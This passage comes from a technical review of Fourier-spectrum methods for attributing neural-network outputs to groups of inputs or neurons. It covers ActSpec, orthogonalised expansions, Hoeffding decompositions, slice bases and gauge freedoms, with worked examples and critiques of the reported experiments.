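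The sum also grows with the size of the group. For random patterns, each squared correlation averages 1/|D|, so the sum is about 2^k/|D|. With γ = 0.1, the filter would begin to reject unrelated variables once a group had about seven members if there were 1,000 patterns, or three if there were 50. A fixed γ therefore limits group size, which helps exclude accidental matches but also rejects larger real groups. Reing and colleagues calculate that the filter multiplies the running time by only a constant, and it can shorten the search by leaving fewer groups to follow.

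### Finding pairs of observed inputs

The bucket weights are a more serious problem for sparse data. Reing and colleagues extend the sampling guarantees to projected functions by rescaling, which works for a single coefficient. But a bucket weight is an average over pairs of inputs, and in a projected function a pair contributes only if both inputs occur in the data.

In *Learning and Fourier Analysis*, Yaroslavtsev distinguishes random samples from queries, where the algorithm chooses which inputs to evaluate. Goldreich-Levin uses queries because it has to change some variables while keeping the others fixed. Rubinfeld and Peng note that no one knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients from uniform random samples alone.

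In the four-point example, no two observed inputs differ only in X1, so at the first split each row can be paired only with itself. This squares each row's output and parity, which removes their signs. Both halves therefore weigh 1/16, whatever the four ±1 outputs are.

In a wide layer, many more splits are affected. With 1,000 random patterns on 100 neurons, there are 499,500 pairs of patterns, and the expected number of pairs that agree on all the undecided neurons reaches one only when about 19 neurons are left. So for roughly the first 80 rounds, all the buckets in a round have the same weight, and any threshold keeps either all of them or none. Keeping all of them would mean tracking about 10^24 buckets. Real activation patterns resemble each other more than random ones do, so such pairs should appear sooner, but the first split always needs two patterns that differ only in one specified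 neuron.

The list is also no longer guaranteed to be short. For a function with ±1 outputs on D, let a(S) be the average, over the observed inputs, of the output times the parity of S. The squares of these averages sum to 2^n/|D| instead of 1, so at most 2^n/(|D|τ²) groups can have an average of size τ or more. The four-point example reaches this limit, with 32/4 = 8 groups that have an average of 1. For 100 neurons, 1,000 patterns and τ = 1/2, the limit is about 5 × 10^27 groups.

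An analyst could create the missing pairs by changing some neurons and running the rest of the network, but this brings back the unobserved patterns that Reing and colleagues wanted to avoid. A simpler option is to give up on large groups and use the Low-Degree Algorithm, which O'Donnell's textbook also covers. It estimates the coefficient of every group up to a chosen size from one batch of random examples. For groups of up to four among 100 neurons, this takes about four million averages, which is manageable. On the observed inputs, the algorithm would give the projected coefficients without pairs, and the redundancy filter could then run on them.

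### Tests on a known function

Reing and colleagues first tested ActSpec on a function of four variables that returns 1 if X3 and X4 are both 1, if the values never increase from X1 to X4, or if they never decrease. Otherwise it returns -1. All 16 inputs occur, so the true spectrum is known.

| Size of coefficient | Groups |
|---|---|
| 5/8 | {3,4} |
| 3/8 | {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} |
| 1/8 | The other twelve, including ∅ |

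The benchmark for each variable is its influence. X1 belongs to two groups with coefficients of size 3/8 and six with coefficients of size 1/8, so its influence is (2 × 9 + 6)/64 = 3/8. X2 has the same influence. X3 and X4 each have an influence of (25 + 9 + 6)/64 = 5/8. The four influences total 2, so the shares are 0.1875 each for X1 and X2 and 0.3125 each for X3 and X4.

Two networks computed this function. One had weights set by hand to compute all 16 parities and add them up. The other was a smaller network that Reing and colleagues trained until its mean squared error was about 2 × 10^-8. They ran eight attribution methods from Captum, a software library, and averaged the results over all samples. They measured each method's error as the total variation distance between its shares and the true ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. One further test added a fifth variable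 that was always 1, and another added 96 variables of random noise.

The last row of the table, calculated here for comparison, shows the error from simply giving every variable an equal share.

| Method | Hand-set network | Trained network | Constant added | Noise added, 1,000 samples | Noise added, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
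| Gradient SHAP | 0.156 | 0.086 | 0.335 | 0.376 | 0.314 |
| Input × gradient | 0.156 | 0.105 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.338 |
| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.185 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.696 | 0.693 |
| Feature ablation | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | not run | not run |
| Shapley sampling | 0.156 | 0.031 | 0.469 | not run | not run |
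| ActSpec | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |
| Equal shares | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.960 | 0.960 |

ActSpec has the lowest error in every column, but the benchmark favours it because influence is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients and ActSpec estimates those coefficients. The other methods were designed to measure something else. Still, a different definition of importance might not have changed the ranking. Shapley effects, which divide each squared coefficient equally among the variables in its group, give shares of about 0.187 and 0.313 for this function, almost the same as influence does.

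The choice of reference input probably explains more of the errors. Shapley values and feature ablation replace some of an input's values with reference values and record the change in output. If the reference values had been +1 or -1, these methods would have evaluated the networks only on the 16 inputs where they agree, and the results would have been almost identical. But the Shapley values had an error of 0.156 for one network and 0.052 for the other, so the reference must have been outside those 16 inputs, most likely at zero, Captum's default. On the hand-set network, seven of the eight methods did worse than equal shares, so part of the test measured how that network behaves at inputs where the Boolean function is undefined.

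The four largest coefficients are not enough to produce the perfect influence estimate that Reing and colleagues report for ActSpec. Those four alone give X1 and X2 an influence of 18/64 each, and X3 and X4 an influence of 34/64 each. After normalising, the shares are 0.173 and 0.327, and the error is 0.029. To get the exact shares of 0.1875 and 0.3125, we have to divide the remaining squared weight of 12/64 equally among the other twelve groups, which adds 6/64 to each variable's influence. Reing and colleagues say that ActSpec used only the four largest coefficients. They do mention that the rest of the spectrum is uniform, but an analyst of an unfamiliar function would not know this from those four.

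### Constant and noise variables

Of these synthetic tests, only the one with a constant variable involves redundancy. Every attribution method gave the constant some importance, and Reing and colleagues report that it often ranked highest. Its true share is zero, so the share a method gives it cannot exceed that method's error. Saliency, which uses the size of the output's gradient, had an error of 0.166, so it gave the constant at most that share. This is less than an equal share of 0.2, so at least one real variable must have ranked higher.

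Reing and colleagues did not report results without the filter, but we can calculate them exactly. Projecting onto the 16 observed inputs out of 32 halves each coefficient and copies the halved value to the group with X5 added. X5 then has an influence of 1/4 out of a total of 5/4 for all five variables, so its share is 0.2, and the error is also 0.2. The filter reduces this error to zero, but even without the filter, the Fourier method would have beaten seven of the eight alternatives.

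Removing constant columns from the data before running any method would solve this particular problem more easily. An attribution to a constant can still be correct, because a trained network can use an input that is always 1 as a bias, and setting that input to zero would then change the network's output. But such an attribution is not evidence that the variable provides information about the output in the data.

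With 96 noise variables, ActSpec's error was 0.042 when each estimate used 1,000 samples and 0.188 when it used 50. Reing and colleagues found that only the largest coefficients, such as the one for {3,4}, appeared reliably in the smaller samples, as we would expect from sampling error. With 50 samples, an estimated coefficient is typically off by about 0.14, which is more than the true size of any of the twelve smallest coefficients. Of the 4,950 pairs of variables, around 30 would have an estimate of size 3/8 or more by chance, but almost none would reach 5/8. With 1,000 samples, the typical error falls to about 0.03.

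These samples come from a function with known outputs on the whole cube, and the noise variables are independent of everything else. The test shows that ActSpec can find a few strong groups among many irrelevant variables, which the original Goldreich-Levin algorithm can also do. It does not show whether the filter works when variables that matter are partially correlated. A better test would use a known function on dependent inputs, such as the balanced strings, and measure how often ActSpec returns the correct group.

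### Pixels and dropout on MNIST

For the next experiments, Reing and colleagues used a pretrained three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. They converted each pixel to black or white and ran ActSpec on the input layer, first with images of only two digits and then with all ten. They marked the pixels in the groups ActSpec returned and those the filter had found redundant with these groups.

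When the task was to tell 0 from 8, the marked pixels lay on the inner bar of the 8. When it was to tell 1 from 7, they covered the top bar of the 7 and areas related to its width and angle. With all ten digits, they traced the general outline of each digit. These results are plausible, but the evaluation was visual and did not measure how much the network's output depended on the marked pixels.

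The comparison with other methods is also open to question. Integrated Gradients and Saliency each ranked roughly the same 100 pixels highest in the two-digit and ten-digit settings, which Reing and colleagues regard as a failure. But both settings used the same network, so an analyst who wants to know which pixels the network uses might expect similar answers. The analyst would expect the answers to change if the goal were to find which pixels separate the classes in a particular dataset. ActSpec's results depend on the dataset by design, because the observed set determines both the coefficients and the filter.

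Reing and colleagues then studied an intermediate layer while varying dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. With more dropout, ActSpec returned smaller groups, and more neurons were redundant with them. They argue that a network trained this way has to concentrate information in fewer neurons and keep spare copies in case some are switched off. They conclude that the representation with dropout is much less distributed.

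The increase in redundancy fits this explanation well. The smaller groups are weaker evidence, because the filter alone could produce them. If dropout makes neurons more correlated, the filter rejects more of them and the groups shrink, even if the output still depends jointly on as many neurons as before. In the extreme case where every neuron is a copy of one balanced neuron, no group can have more than one member. Running the search with and without the filter at each dropout level would help separate the two effects.

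### Interventions in RoBERTa

The largest experiment used a version of the language model RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to recognise emotions in text. Reing and colleagues analysed the neurons of the feed-forward block in layer 10. Because the model has a separate activation pattern for each token (a word or part of a word) but makes one decision per sentence, they treated all the tokens in a sentence as a batch and applied any change to a neuron at every token. This departs from the theory, in which each pattern has its own output.

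ActSpec returned a small collection of groups of up to four neurons. To test them, Reing and colleagues set each neuron in a group to zero if it was active and to its average activation if it was not. They did this for 6,400 sentences chosen at random from the 43,410 in the training set. In 32.4% of cases, changing at least one of the groups altered the model's decision. In 0.96% of cases, changing a whole group had a different result from changing its neurons individually.

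There is no comparison with random groups of the same size, so it is hard to know whether 32.4% is high. The figure also depends on the number of groups tested. If ten arbitrary groups each independently changed the decision in 4% of sentences, at least one would do so in about a third of sentences. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) does use a random control, comparing the effect of removing an identified group of attention heads with the effect of removing a matched random group.

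The 0.96% is more relevant to whether neurons work jointly, but it is small, about 61 cases if it refers to all 6,400 sentences. In one, a fan of a horror-film podcast wrote that they did not usually like horror. Changing neuron 700 altered the predicted emotion, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. Reing and colleagues infer that the changes to 436 and 744 counteracted the change to 700, and call this preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters.

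Neurons can counteract each other without interacting. Suppose the winning emotion leads by 1 logit. Changing neuron 700 lowers the lead by 1.5, which reverses the decision, and changing each of the other two raises it by 0.4. If the effects add up, changing all three leaves a lead of 0.3, so the decision stays the same. A better test would compare the change in logits when the whole group is changed with the sum of the changes when each neuron is changed separately. Any difference would be evidence of an interaction, which a change in the final decision cannot provide on its own.

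### Earlier and later work

The same researchers had studied joint effects in *Influence Decompositions For Neural Network Attribution* (2021), which classifies the influence of inputs by how many must change together to alter a network's classification. For the majority of three bits at (1,1,1), changing one bit leaves the output the same, but changing any two alters it. They argue that methods which change only a few inputs at a time miss important properties of a network, and they report tests on synthetic functions, MNIST and ImageNet. ActSpec instead looks for joint effects in the spectrum of the observed data, which avoids checking every group of inputs but makes redundancy a problem.

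ActSpec has had little visible follow-up, and no one appears to have published a replication of its results. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026) briefly mentions it as the first direct application of Goldreich-Levin to neural networks. The paper also compares Goldreich-Levin with other ways of estimating coefficients, on parity, majority and comparison functions of 16 variables. Using the majority function's known symmetry raised accuracy on it from 72% to 86%. These experiments allow queries at any input, so they do not test ActSpec's filter or its use on sparse activation data.

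## Replacing parities with functions that do not overlap

Activation Spectroscopy keeps the parities and rejects some of the groups, but the parities themselves can also be replaced. They overlap on real data because they are orthogonal (have an average product of zero) only when all 2^n inputs are weighted equally. Several researchers have therefore built replacement functions that do not overlap on the inputs that actually occur. In the four-point example, one of these methods reduces the eight equal coefficients to one, but which group gets it depends on a convention.

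### Subtracting what earlier groups provide

*Finding Relevant Information via a Discrete Fourier Expansion* (Heidari, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gram-Schmidt procedure, a standard way to make functions orthogonal by taking them one at a time and subtracting from each its overlap with the earlier ones.

They first centre and rescale the variables. If variable i has mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i in the data, the function for a group S is

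φ_S(x) = Π_{i in S} (x_i - μ_i)/σ_i.

Centring solves one problem with ActSpec's filter, because a neuron that is rarely on no longer looks like a copy of the constant parity. The analyst first has to remove any variable that never changes, because its standard deviation is zero. In the four-point example, this removes X5.

The groups then enter in a fixed order: ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2}, {3}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3}, {4} and so on. Each new variable comes after all the groups that contain only earlier variables. When the procedure reaches a group S, it computes the residual

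r_S = φ_S - Σ_T ⟨ψ_T, φ_S⟩ ψ_T,

where T runs over the earlier groups and the angle brackets stand for the average product over the data. The norm of the residual is the square root of its average square. If the norm is positive, dividing the residual by it gives the new basis function ψ_S. If it is zero, the group drops out.

The surviving functions are orthonormal on the data, and there are as many of them as there are distinct observed patterns. Every function f on those patterns therefore has exactly one expansion in this basis, and each coefficient is the average of f·ψ_S over the data. Parseval's identity holds again, so the squared coefficients sum to the average of f² over the data.

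On the six balanced four-bit strings with output x1x2, the projected function has eight non-zero coefficients, and ActSpec's filter can reject the correct pair. The orthogonalised expansion has only two non-zero coefficients, -1/3 for the constant and 0.94 for {1,2}.

But correlated groups can still receive credit for each other. If the output is x1x3 instead, the coefficients are -1/3 for the constant, -0.47 for {1,2} and 0.82 for {1,3}. The products x1x2 and x1x3 are correlated, and {1,2} comes first, so its coefficient includes everything the two products have in common.

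### How the order assigns the credit

In the four-point example, the functions for ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,2} are orthogonal. They span all four dimensions, one for each observed row, so every later group has a residual of zero. The output equals ψ_{1,2}, with a coefficient of 1, and X3 counts as redundant. If we start with X3, the output is ψ_{3} and the group {1,2} is redundant instead.

| Order of variables | Surviving groups | Group credited with the output | Redundant variables |
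|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3, X4 | ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2} | {1,2} | X3, X4 |
| X3, X1, X2, X4 | ∅, {3}, {1}, {1,3} | {3} | X2, X4 |
| X4, X1, X2, X3 | ∅, {4}, {1}, {1,4} | {4} | X2, X3 |

Each expansion is orthogonal, fits the data perfectly and has a single non-zero coefficient. An analyst who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the others exist.

The credit goes to {3} in ten of the 24 possible orders of the four variables, to {4} in ten and to {1,2} in four. Averaging over the orders and dividing the pair's share equally gives 5/12 each to X3 and X4 and 1/12 each to X1 and X2, which are the conditional Shapley values calculated earlier. Averaging therefore treats the variables fairly, but loses the short expansion that made orthogonalisation attractive.

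The order can also change how many variables survive. In the small exclusive-or network of Yerrapati and colleagues, the two inputs determine the hidden OR and AND neurons, so only two variables survive if the inputs come first. If the AND neuron comes first and the OR neuron second, three variables survive, the two neurons and one input, because the neurons' values do not determine which input is on when only one is.

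Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that different orders produce different functions. They also point out that the inner products computed along the way give an equation for each redundancy. In the four-point example, the equations are X3 = X1X2 and X4 = X1X2. Reporting these equations alongside the single coefficient would show the reader that X3 and X4 explain the output equally well.

### The residual norm and conditional entropy

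For on-off variables, the squared residual norm of a single variable X_i is the fraction of its variance that cannot be predicted from the earlier variables. When the procedure reaches X_i, the basis can already express any function of those variables, so the residual is the difference between the rescaled X_i and its best prediction from them. ActSpec's filter uses a sum of squared correlations, which for a balanced and independent group equals 1 minus this fraction.

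The residual norm falls slowly as two variables become more alike. If a balanced neuron agrees with an earlier one in 95% of patterns, its residual norm is 0.44. At 99% agreement it is still 0.20, so a small threshold removes only near-perfect copies.

Heidari, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Information Sufficiency via Fourier Expansion*, connect the norm to entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. They call a set of features J sufficiently informative if

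H(X | X_J) = 0,

meaning that no uncertainty about any feature remains once we know the features in J. The aim is to find the smallest such set. They prove that the features with residual norms above a small enough threshold are sufficiently informative. For ±1 features, they also prove that some order of the variables gives a smallest possible set. The proof puts the members of a smallest set first, so it doesn't help an analyst who has yet to find one.

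There may also be several smallest sets. The four rows of the four-point example hold two bits of information, and every pair of variables from X1 to X4 except X3 and X4 provides both bits, so five sets are equally good by this definition. The definition also does not depend on the output. X3 alone is enough to predict the output, but every sufficiently informative set needs a second variable to recover the remaining features.

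For thresholds that are not negligibly small, Heidari, Sreedharan and colleagues derive a bound in *Sufficiently Informative and Relevant Features* under which the remaining entropy goes to zero as the threshold does. But the bound applies only if the threshold is no larger than the smallest non-zero size of any residual on any input. For the neuron with 99% agreement, that size is 0.02, while removing the neuron requires a threshold of 0.20. The bound therefore provides no guarantee for ordinary noisy copies, although removing this one would lose only 0.08 bits.

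### The depth-limited algorithm

The full procedure goes through 2^n groups. Heidari and colleagues' practical version, Unsupervised Fourier Feature Selection (UFFS), considers only groups of up to t variables, where t is usually at most 3. It also splits the features into batches and works on each batch separately. A batch of 40 features at depth 3 has 10,701 groups, compared with about 10^12 without the depth limit. But the algorithm can miss a feature that depends on a product of four others, or on features in a different batch.

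In their experiments, they ran the procedure three times, at depths 1, 2 and 3, and each run started from the features the previous run had kept. In the four-point example, the first run would remove X4 as a copy of X3, and the second would remove X3 because it equals X1X2. A function that depends only on X3 would then have to be written using both X1 and X2.

The synthetic test of UFFS had 30 features, of which ten were informative, ten were products of three randomly chosen informative features, and ten were weighted sums of five. The label was the sign of a random polynomial in the informative features. UFFS selected features without using the labels, and a classifier then tested how well the selected features predicted them. When the informative features took values of ±1, UFFS kept 11 of the 30 features, and accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 87.0% for all 30. Three other unsupervised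 methods, limited to the same number of features, reached between 64.3% and 71.0%.

This is a good result, but the test favors the algorithm because the non-linear redundancies are products of three features, which matches the depth of the final run. A harder test would include products of four or five features.

The table gives results on this test and on five real datasets. The last column shows the best of the three other methods.

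| Dataset | Samples | Features | Kept | Accuracy with all (%) | Accuracy with UFFS (%) | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ±1 | 1,000 | 30 | 11 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 71.0 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 9,298 | 256 | 93 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Isolet (spoken letters) | 1,560 | 617 | 309 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| COIL20 (images of objects) | 1,440 | 1,024 | 331 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
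| Musk (molecules) | 467 | 166 | 35 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| ALL AML (leukaemia samples) | 72 | 7,128 | 39 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |

On Musk, the error rate nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.3%, so the features that UFFS removed must have contained useful information. The small sample may be part of the reason. With 467 samples, at most 467 functions can be linearly independent. At depth 3, the first 14 features in a batch already produce 470 groups, whose functions can span all 467 dimensions. Every later feature in the batch then has a residual of zero, whether or not it is redundant. USPS has enough samples to avoid this limit, and its accuracy hardly changed.

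The same limit affects ALL AML more severely. After centring, 72 samples allow at most 71 independent features, so more than 7,000 features were bound to be marked redundant even in the first run. That count is a result of the shortage of samples, and we can learn little about the genes from it.

A small residual can also matter more than its size suggests. If an output depends on whether two nearly identical neurons disagree, removing one of them removes information needed to predict the output. UFFS cannot detect this because it doesn't use the output. Heidari and colleagues' supervised version does use the labels. In tests on three datasets, its accuracy was fairly stable at larger depths but sometimes fell, which they attribute to having more coefficients to estimate.

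### The Hoeffding decomposition

A second approach avoids choosing an order. In 1948, Hoeffding showed how to write a function of independent inputs as a sum of parts, one for each group of variables:

f(x) = Σ_S f_S(x_S).

Each part depends only on the variables in its group, and the parts are orthogonal to each other. This decomposition is also called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). For independent, balanced bits, each part is a Fourier term, f̂(S)χ_S(x).

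When inputs are dependent, we cannot in general require all the parts to be orthogonal. Later statisticians therefore used a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires the part for a group S to have an average product of zero with every function of a smaller group inside S. The part for {1,2} then contains nothing that a function of X1 or X2 alone could provide. But the parts for {1} and {2} may overlap, because neither group contains the other.

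*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls computing this decomposition "a difficult and open problem" and notes that closed formulas exist only for independent inputs. Binary inputs are an important exception. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) solved the case of two dependent bits, and Ferrere and colleagues extended the solution to any number, provided that every combination of inputs has a positive probability. They replace each parity with a scaled parity,

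ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| p_S(x_S)),

where p_S(x_S) is the probability of the values that x has on the group S. If all inputs are equally likely, this probability is 1/2^|S|, and the scaled parity is the ordinary one.

The scaling makes the average product of ψ_S and any function h of a smaller group T inside S equal to zero. The average weights each combination of values on S by its probability, which cancels the p_S in the denominator. This leaves the sum of χ_S times h over all 2^|S| combinations, divided by 2^|S|. Flipping a variable that is in S but not in T reverses the sign of χ_S and leaves h unchanged, so the terms cancel in pairs.

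For two balanced bits with correlation r, the single-variable functions are still x1 and x2, and their average product is still r. The pair function becomes

ψ_{1,2}(x) = (x1x2 - r)/(1 - r²).

It is orthogonal to the constant, x1 and x2, but x1 and x2 still overlap. So the squared coefficients no longer add up to the average of f², and we have to solve a system of linear equations to find the coefficients.

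In return, every function has exactly one expansion in scaled parities if all inputs are possible, as Ferrere and colleagues prove. They also show that if a function ignores a variable, every group containing that variable has a coefficient of zero. X4 would therefore get no credit in a model that computes X3, however strongly the two were correlated.

When the correlation is high, this result depends on rare inputs. The decomposition gives a copy of X1 coefficients of 1 for {1} and 0 for {2}, and gives the OR of X1 and X2 a coefficient of 1/2 for each. But the two functions differ only when X1 is off and X2 is on. With r = 0.99, the bits are unequal in only about five of 1,000 patterns. The scaled pair function equals -100 on those patterns and about 0.5 on the rest, so a few unusual examples can have a large effect on the coefficients.

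### When inputs are missing

The cancellation in the proof requires every combination of values to occur. In the four-point example, X3 and X4 always match, so only two of their four combinations occur. Each has probability 1/2, so ψ_{3,4} equals 1/2 in every row. Hierarchical orthogonality requires ψ_{3,4} to be orthogonal to the constant function, which is impossible for a nonzero constant. Ferrere and colleagues say that their method for missing inputs keeps hierarchical orthogonality, but it does not in this example.

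The expansion is also no longer unique, because the scaled parities can express any function on the observed inputs in infinitely many ways. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no canonical, unified extension" for such data. They choose an expansion by penalised regression, which minimises the fitting error plus a penalty on the coefficients.

The simplest version chooses the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the four-point example, all eight groups that match the output still share it, but their scaled parities now differ in size. The group of all five variables takes four combinations of values, each with probability 1/4, so its scaled parity has size 1/(32 × 1/4) = 1/8. For {3}, the size is 1/(2 × 1/2) = 1. Each group's share of the output is proportional to the square of this size.

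| Groups | Size of scaled parity | Share of the output for each |
|---|---|---|
| {3}, {4}, {1,2} | 1 | 26.1% |
| {3,5}, {4,5}, {1,2,5} | 1/2 | 6.5% |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1/4 | 1.6% |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 1/8 | 0.4% |

With ordinary parities, the same rule gives each group 12.5%, as in the projected spectrum. The scaling therefore almost eliminates the misleading five-variable term. It reduces the total share of groups containing X5 from half to a fifth, although X5 is a constant and should have no share. It does not separate {3}, {4} and {1,2}.

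In their experiments, Ferrere and colleagues removed constant variables, considered groups of at most two and used the Elastic Net, which penalises both the absolute values of the coefficients and their squares. With a weak penalty, it would give {3}, {4} and {1,2} a third of the output each. With a penalty on absolute values alone (the LASSO), any division among the three would do equally well, as long as no coefficient was negative. The squared term makes the answer unique by favouring equal shares, whatever the model computes, so if the model computes X3, two-thirds of the output goes to groups it doesn't use.

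### Results on six datasets

Ferrere and colleagues also measured fidelity, the fraction of the variance in a model's predictions that the expansion reproduces, on the six datasets from their comparison with SHAP. They measured it for tree-based models on all six datasets and for neural networks on four of them.

| Dataset | Binary features | Rows | Largest group | Fidelity, trees | Fidelity, neural network | Time for trees (seconds) |
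|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 13 | 8,192 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| kr-vs-kp | 35 | 3,196 | 1 | 0.90 | not run | 0.02 |
| SGEMM | 40 | 241,600 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 35 |
| GB1 | 80 | 149,361 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 8,124 | 1 | 1.00 | not run | 0.18 |
| avGFP | 233 | 54,025 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The method is fast, and single variables and pairs reproduce most of the behaviour of most models. GB1 is the clearest exception, with about a third of the variance unexplained. The high fidelity for the avGFP trees is less impressive because the trees themselves predicted the data poorly, with a score of 0.59. Ferrere and colleagues suggest that the trees had learned only simple additive effects.

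None of these datasets tests the uniqueness theorem on dependent inputs. Entacmaea contains each of the 2^13 = 8,192 possible inputs exactly once, so the scaled parities are ordinary parities and the method is standard Fourier analysis. The other five datasets are missing almost all possible inputs, so their results depend on the penalty. A useful addition would be a dataset in which every input occurs but some are much more common than others.

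Fidelity also does not measure whether the credit went to the right variables. In the four-point example, X3, X4 and X1X2 each reproduce the output perfectly, so each would have a fidelity of 1. To test the credit, researchers would need models with known formulas and data that several formulas fit.

### Inputs with a fixed number of ones

Sometimes we know in advance which inputs can occur. For example, a one-hot row has exactly one bit on, and a balanced string has half its bits on. Each of these kinds of input forms a slice of the cube, which is the set of all n-bit strings with exactly k ones. Filmus (2014), in *Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube*, constructs an explicit orthogonal basis for functions on a slice. The four-point example is not a slice, because its rows do not all have the same number of ones.

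Filmus codes the bits as 0 and 1 and uses differences between them instead of products of signs. For one-hot inputs, the basis consists of the constant and, for each b from 2 to n, the function

χ_b(x) = (x_1 - x_b) + (x_2 - x_b) + ... + (x_{b-1} - x_b).

This function compares option b with all the options before it. For three options, the functions are 1, x1 - x2 and x1 + x2 - 2x3. On the three possible inputs, the last two take the values (1, -1, 0) and (1, 1, -2), whose products add to zero. A category with ten options needs ten of these functions, instead of 1,024 parities that overlap heavily.

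For larger k, the basis also includes sums of products of such differences. The number of functions always equals the number of strings in the slice, so none is superfluous. For the balanced strings of four bits, there are six. One of them is

u = (x1 - x3)(x2 - x4) + (x2 - x3)(x1 - x4),

which equals 2 when the first two bits match and -1 otherwise. The ±1 output that says whether the first two bits match is therefore -1/3 + (2/3)u. A constant and one term replace the eight coefficients of the projected function. The term u also treats the first pair of bits and the last pair alike. This is appropriate, because on balanced strings the first two bits match exactly when the last two do.

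But the basis depends on the order of the variables, as Filmus points out. If the output says whether bits 1 and 3 match, the expansion becomes

-1/3 + (x1 - x2)(x3 - x4) - u/3,

with one more term. The two outputs are equally complicated and differ only in how we number the bits. An analyst who counted terms would wrongly conclude that the second is more complex.

Filmus also redefines influence to avoid this problem. Flipping one bit would produce a string outside the slice, so he swaps two bits and defines the influence of the pair as half the average squared change in the output. When the output indicates whether the first two bits match, swapping bits 1 and 2 has no effect, and neither does swapping bits 3 and 4. Swapping a bit from the first pair with one from the second changes the output on four of the six strings, which gives an influence of 4/3. The influences show how the output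 groups the bits, can be computed without unobserved strings and do not depend on the order of the variables.

Functions on a slice can also be written without choosing an order. *Harmonicity and invariance on slices of the Boolean cube* (2015) proves that each function has a unique expression as a harmonic polynomial of limited degree. A polynomial is harmonic if its partial derivatives add up to zero, which for one-hot inputs requires the coefficients of the individual bits to add up to zero. For example, the output that equals 1 for the first of three options becomes 1/3 + (2/3)x1 - (1/3)x2 - (1/3)x3, and renumbering the options only reorders the coefficients. However, the products of bits in such a polynomial are not orthogonal.

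Filmus's basis is orthogonal only if reordering the bits does not change the probabilities. Real categories rarely meet this condition because some options are more common than others. If we count each distinct pattern once, as the projection does, the condition holds as long as every option occurs. In a network layer, the number of active neurons usually varies between examples, so slices are more useful for encoded input features than for hidden layers.

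### Parameters that predictions cannot determine

Biologists face the same choice when they model how a DNA or protein sequence affects its function. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe changes to a model's parameters that leave all its predictions unchanged. They call these gauge freedoms, a term from physics. One-hot encoding creates them because the bits for each position always sum to 1, so we can add a number to all the coefficients at a position and subtract it from the model's constant term.

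Two common conventions remove this freedom. The zero-sum convention makes the coefficients at each position add up to zero, which for a single position is the harmonic condition above. The wild-type convention measures every change from a chosen reference sequence. If one position has three options with outputs 5, 2 and 2, the zero-sum convention gives a constant of 3 and coefficients of 2, -1 and -1. With the first option as the reference, the wild-type convention gives a constant of 5 and coefficients of 0, -3 and -3. The difference between any two options is the same in both cases, so it is safe to interpret, but a single coefficient is not because it depends on the convention.

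Posfai and colleagues show that a penalty on squared coefficients selects a convention but also changes the model's predictions. For either convention above, they can construct a penalty on the coefficients that affects the predictions in the same way, so this effect does not restrict the choice of convention. An analyst can instead fit the predictions first and then rewrite the coefficients under whichever convention suits the question.

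The GB1 dataset, used both in their work and in Ferrere and colleagues' experiments, shows how large this freedom can be. It covers four positions in a protein, each with 20 possible amino acids. Ferrere and colleagues' regression had 3,241 columns, one for each group of up to two bits, but a function built from single positions and pairs of positions has only 1 + 4 × 19 + 6 × 19² = 2,243 independent parameters. At least 998 columns are therefore redundant. The data already contain 93% of the 160,000 possible sequences, and adding the rest would not remove this redundancy because it comes from the encoding.

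Multiplying one-hot bases for the four positions would give 2,243 functions for the same model. These functions would be orthogonal if all 160,000 sequences occurred, and nearly orthogonal with 93% of them. The analyst would still have to choose a basis for each position, but this choice would not change the total contribution of any position or pair of positions when all sequences are weighted equally.

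## Choosing one expansion among many that fit

The four-point example fixes the output for four of the 32 possible inputs and leaves the other 28 open. Each way of filling them in gives an interpolator, a function on all 32 inputs that agrees with the data, and different interpolators have different spectra. An analyst who reports one spectrum has therefore applied some rule for choosing among them, if only by default. Reing and colleagues enter a zero for each unobserved output. Other rules reduce the eight terms to two or even one, and lead to different predictions for inputs outside the data.

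### What zero-filling minimises

Parseval's identity shows which interpolator the zeros produce. For any interpolator h,

Σ_S ĥ(S)² = 2^-n (Σ_{x in D} f(x)² + Σ_{x not in D} h(x)²).

The first sum on the right is the same for every interpolator, because they all agree with f on the observed set. The second sum is smallest when h is zero at every unobserved input. The projected function g is therefore the one interpolator with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the four-point example, this sum is 1/8 for g, compared with 1 for X3.

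This explains why redundant parities share the weight equally. To fit the data, the eight coefficients in the block of {3} must add up to 1. The sum of their squares is 1 if one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, 1/2 if two are 1/2 and the rest are 0, and 1/8 if all eight are 1/8. Equal shares give the smallest sum of squares for a fixed total, whatever the model computes.

Partially redundant parities also receive weight for this reason. For the balanced strings with output x1x2, spreading the output over eight terms instead of one lowers the sum of squared coefficients from 1 to 3/8.

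### Four rules for the same four rows

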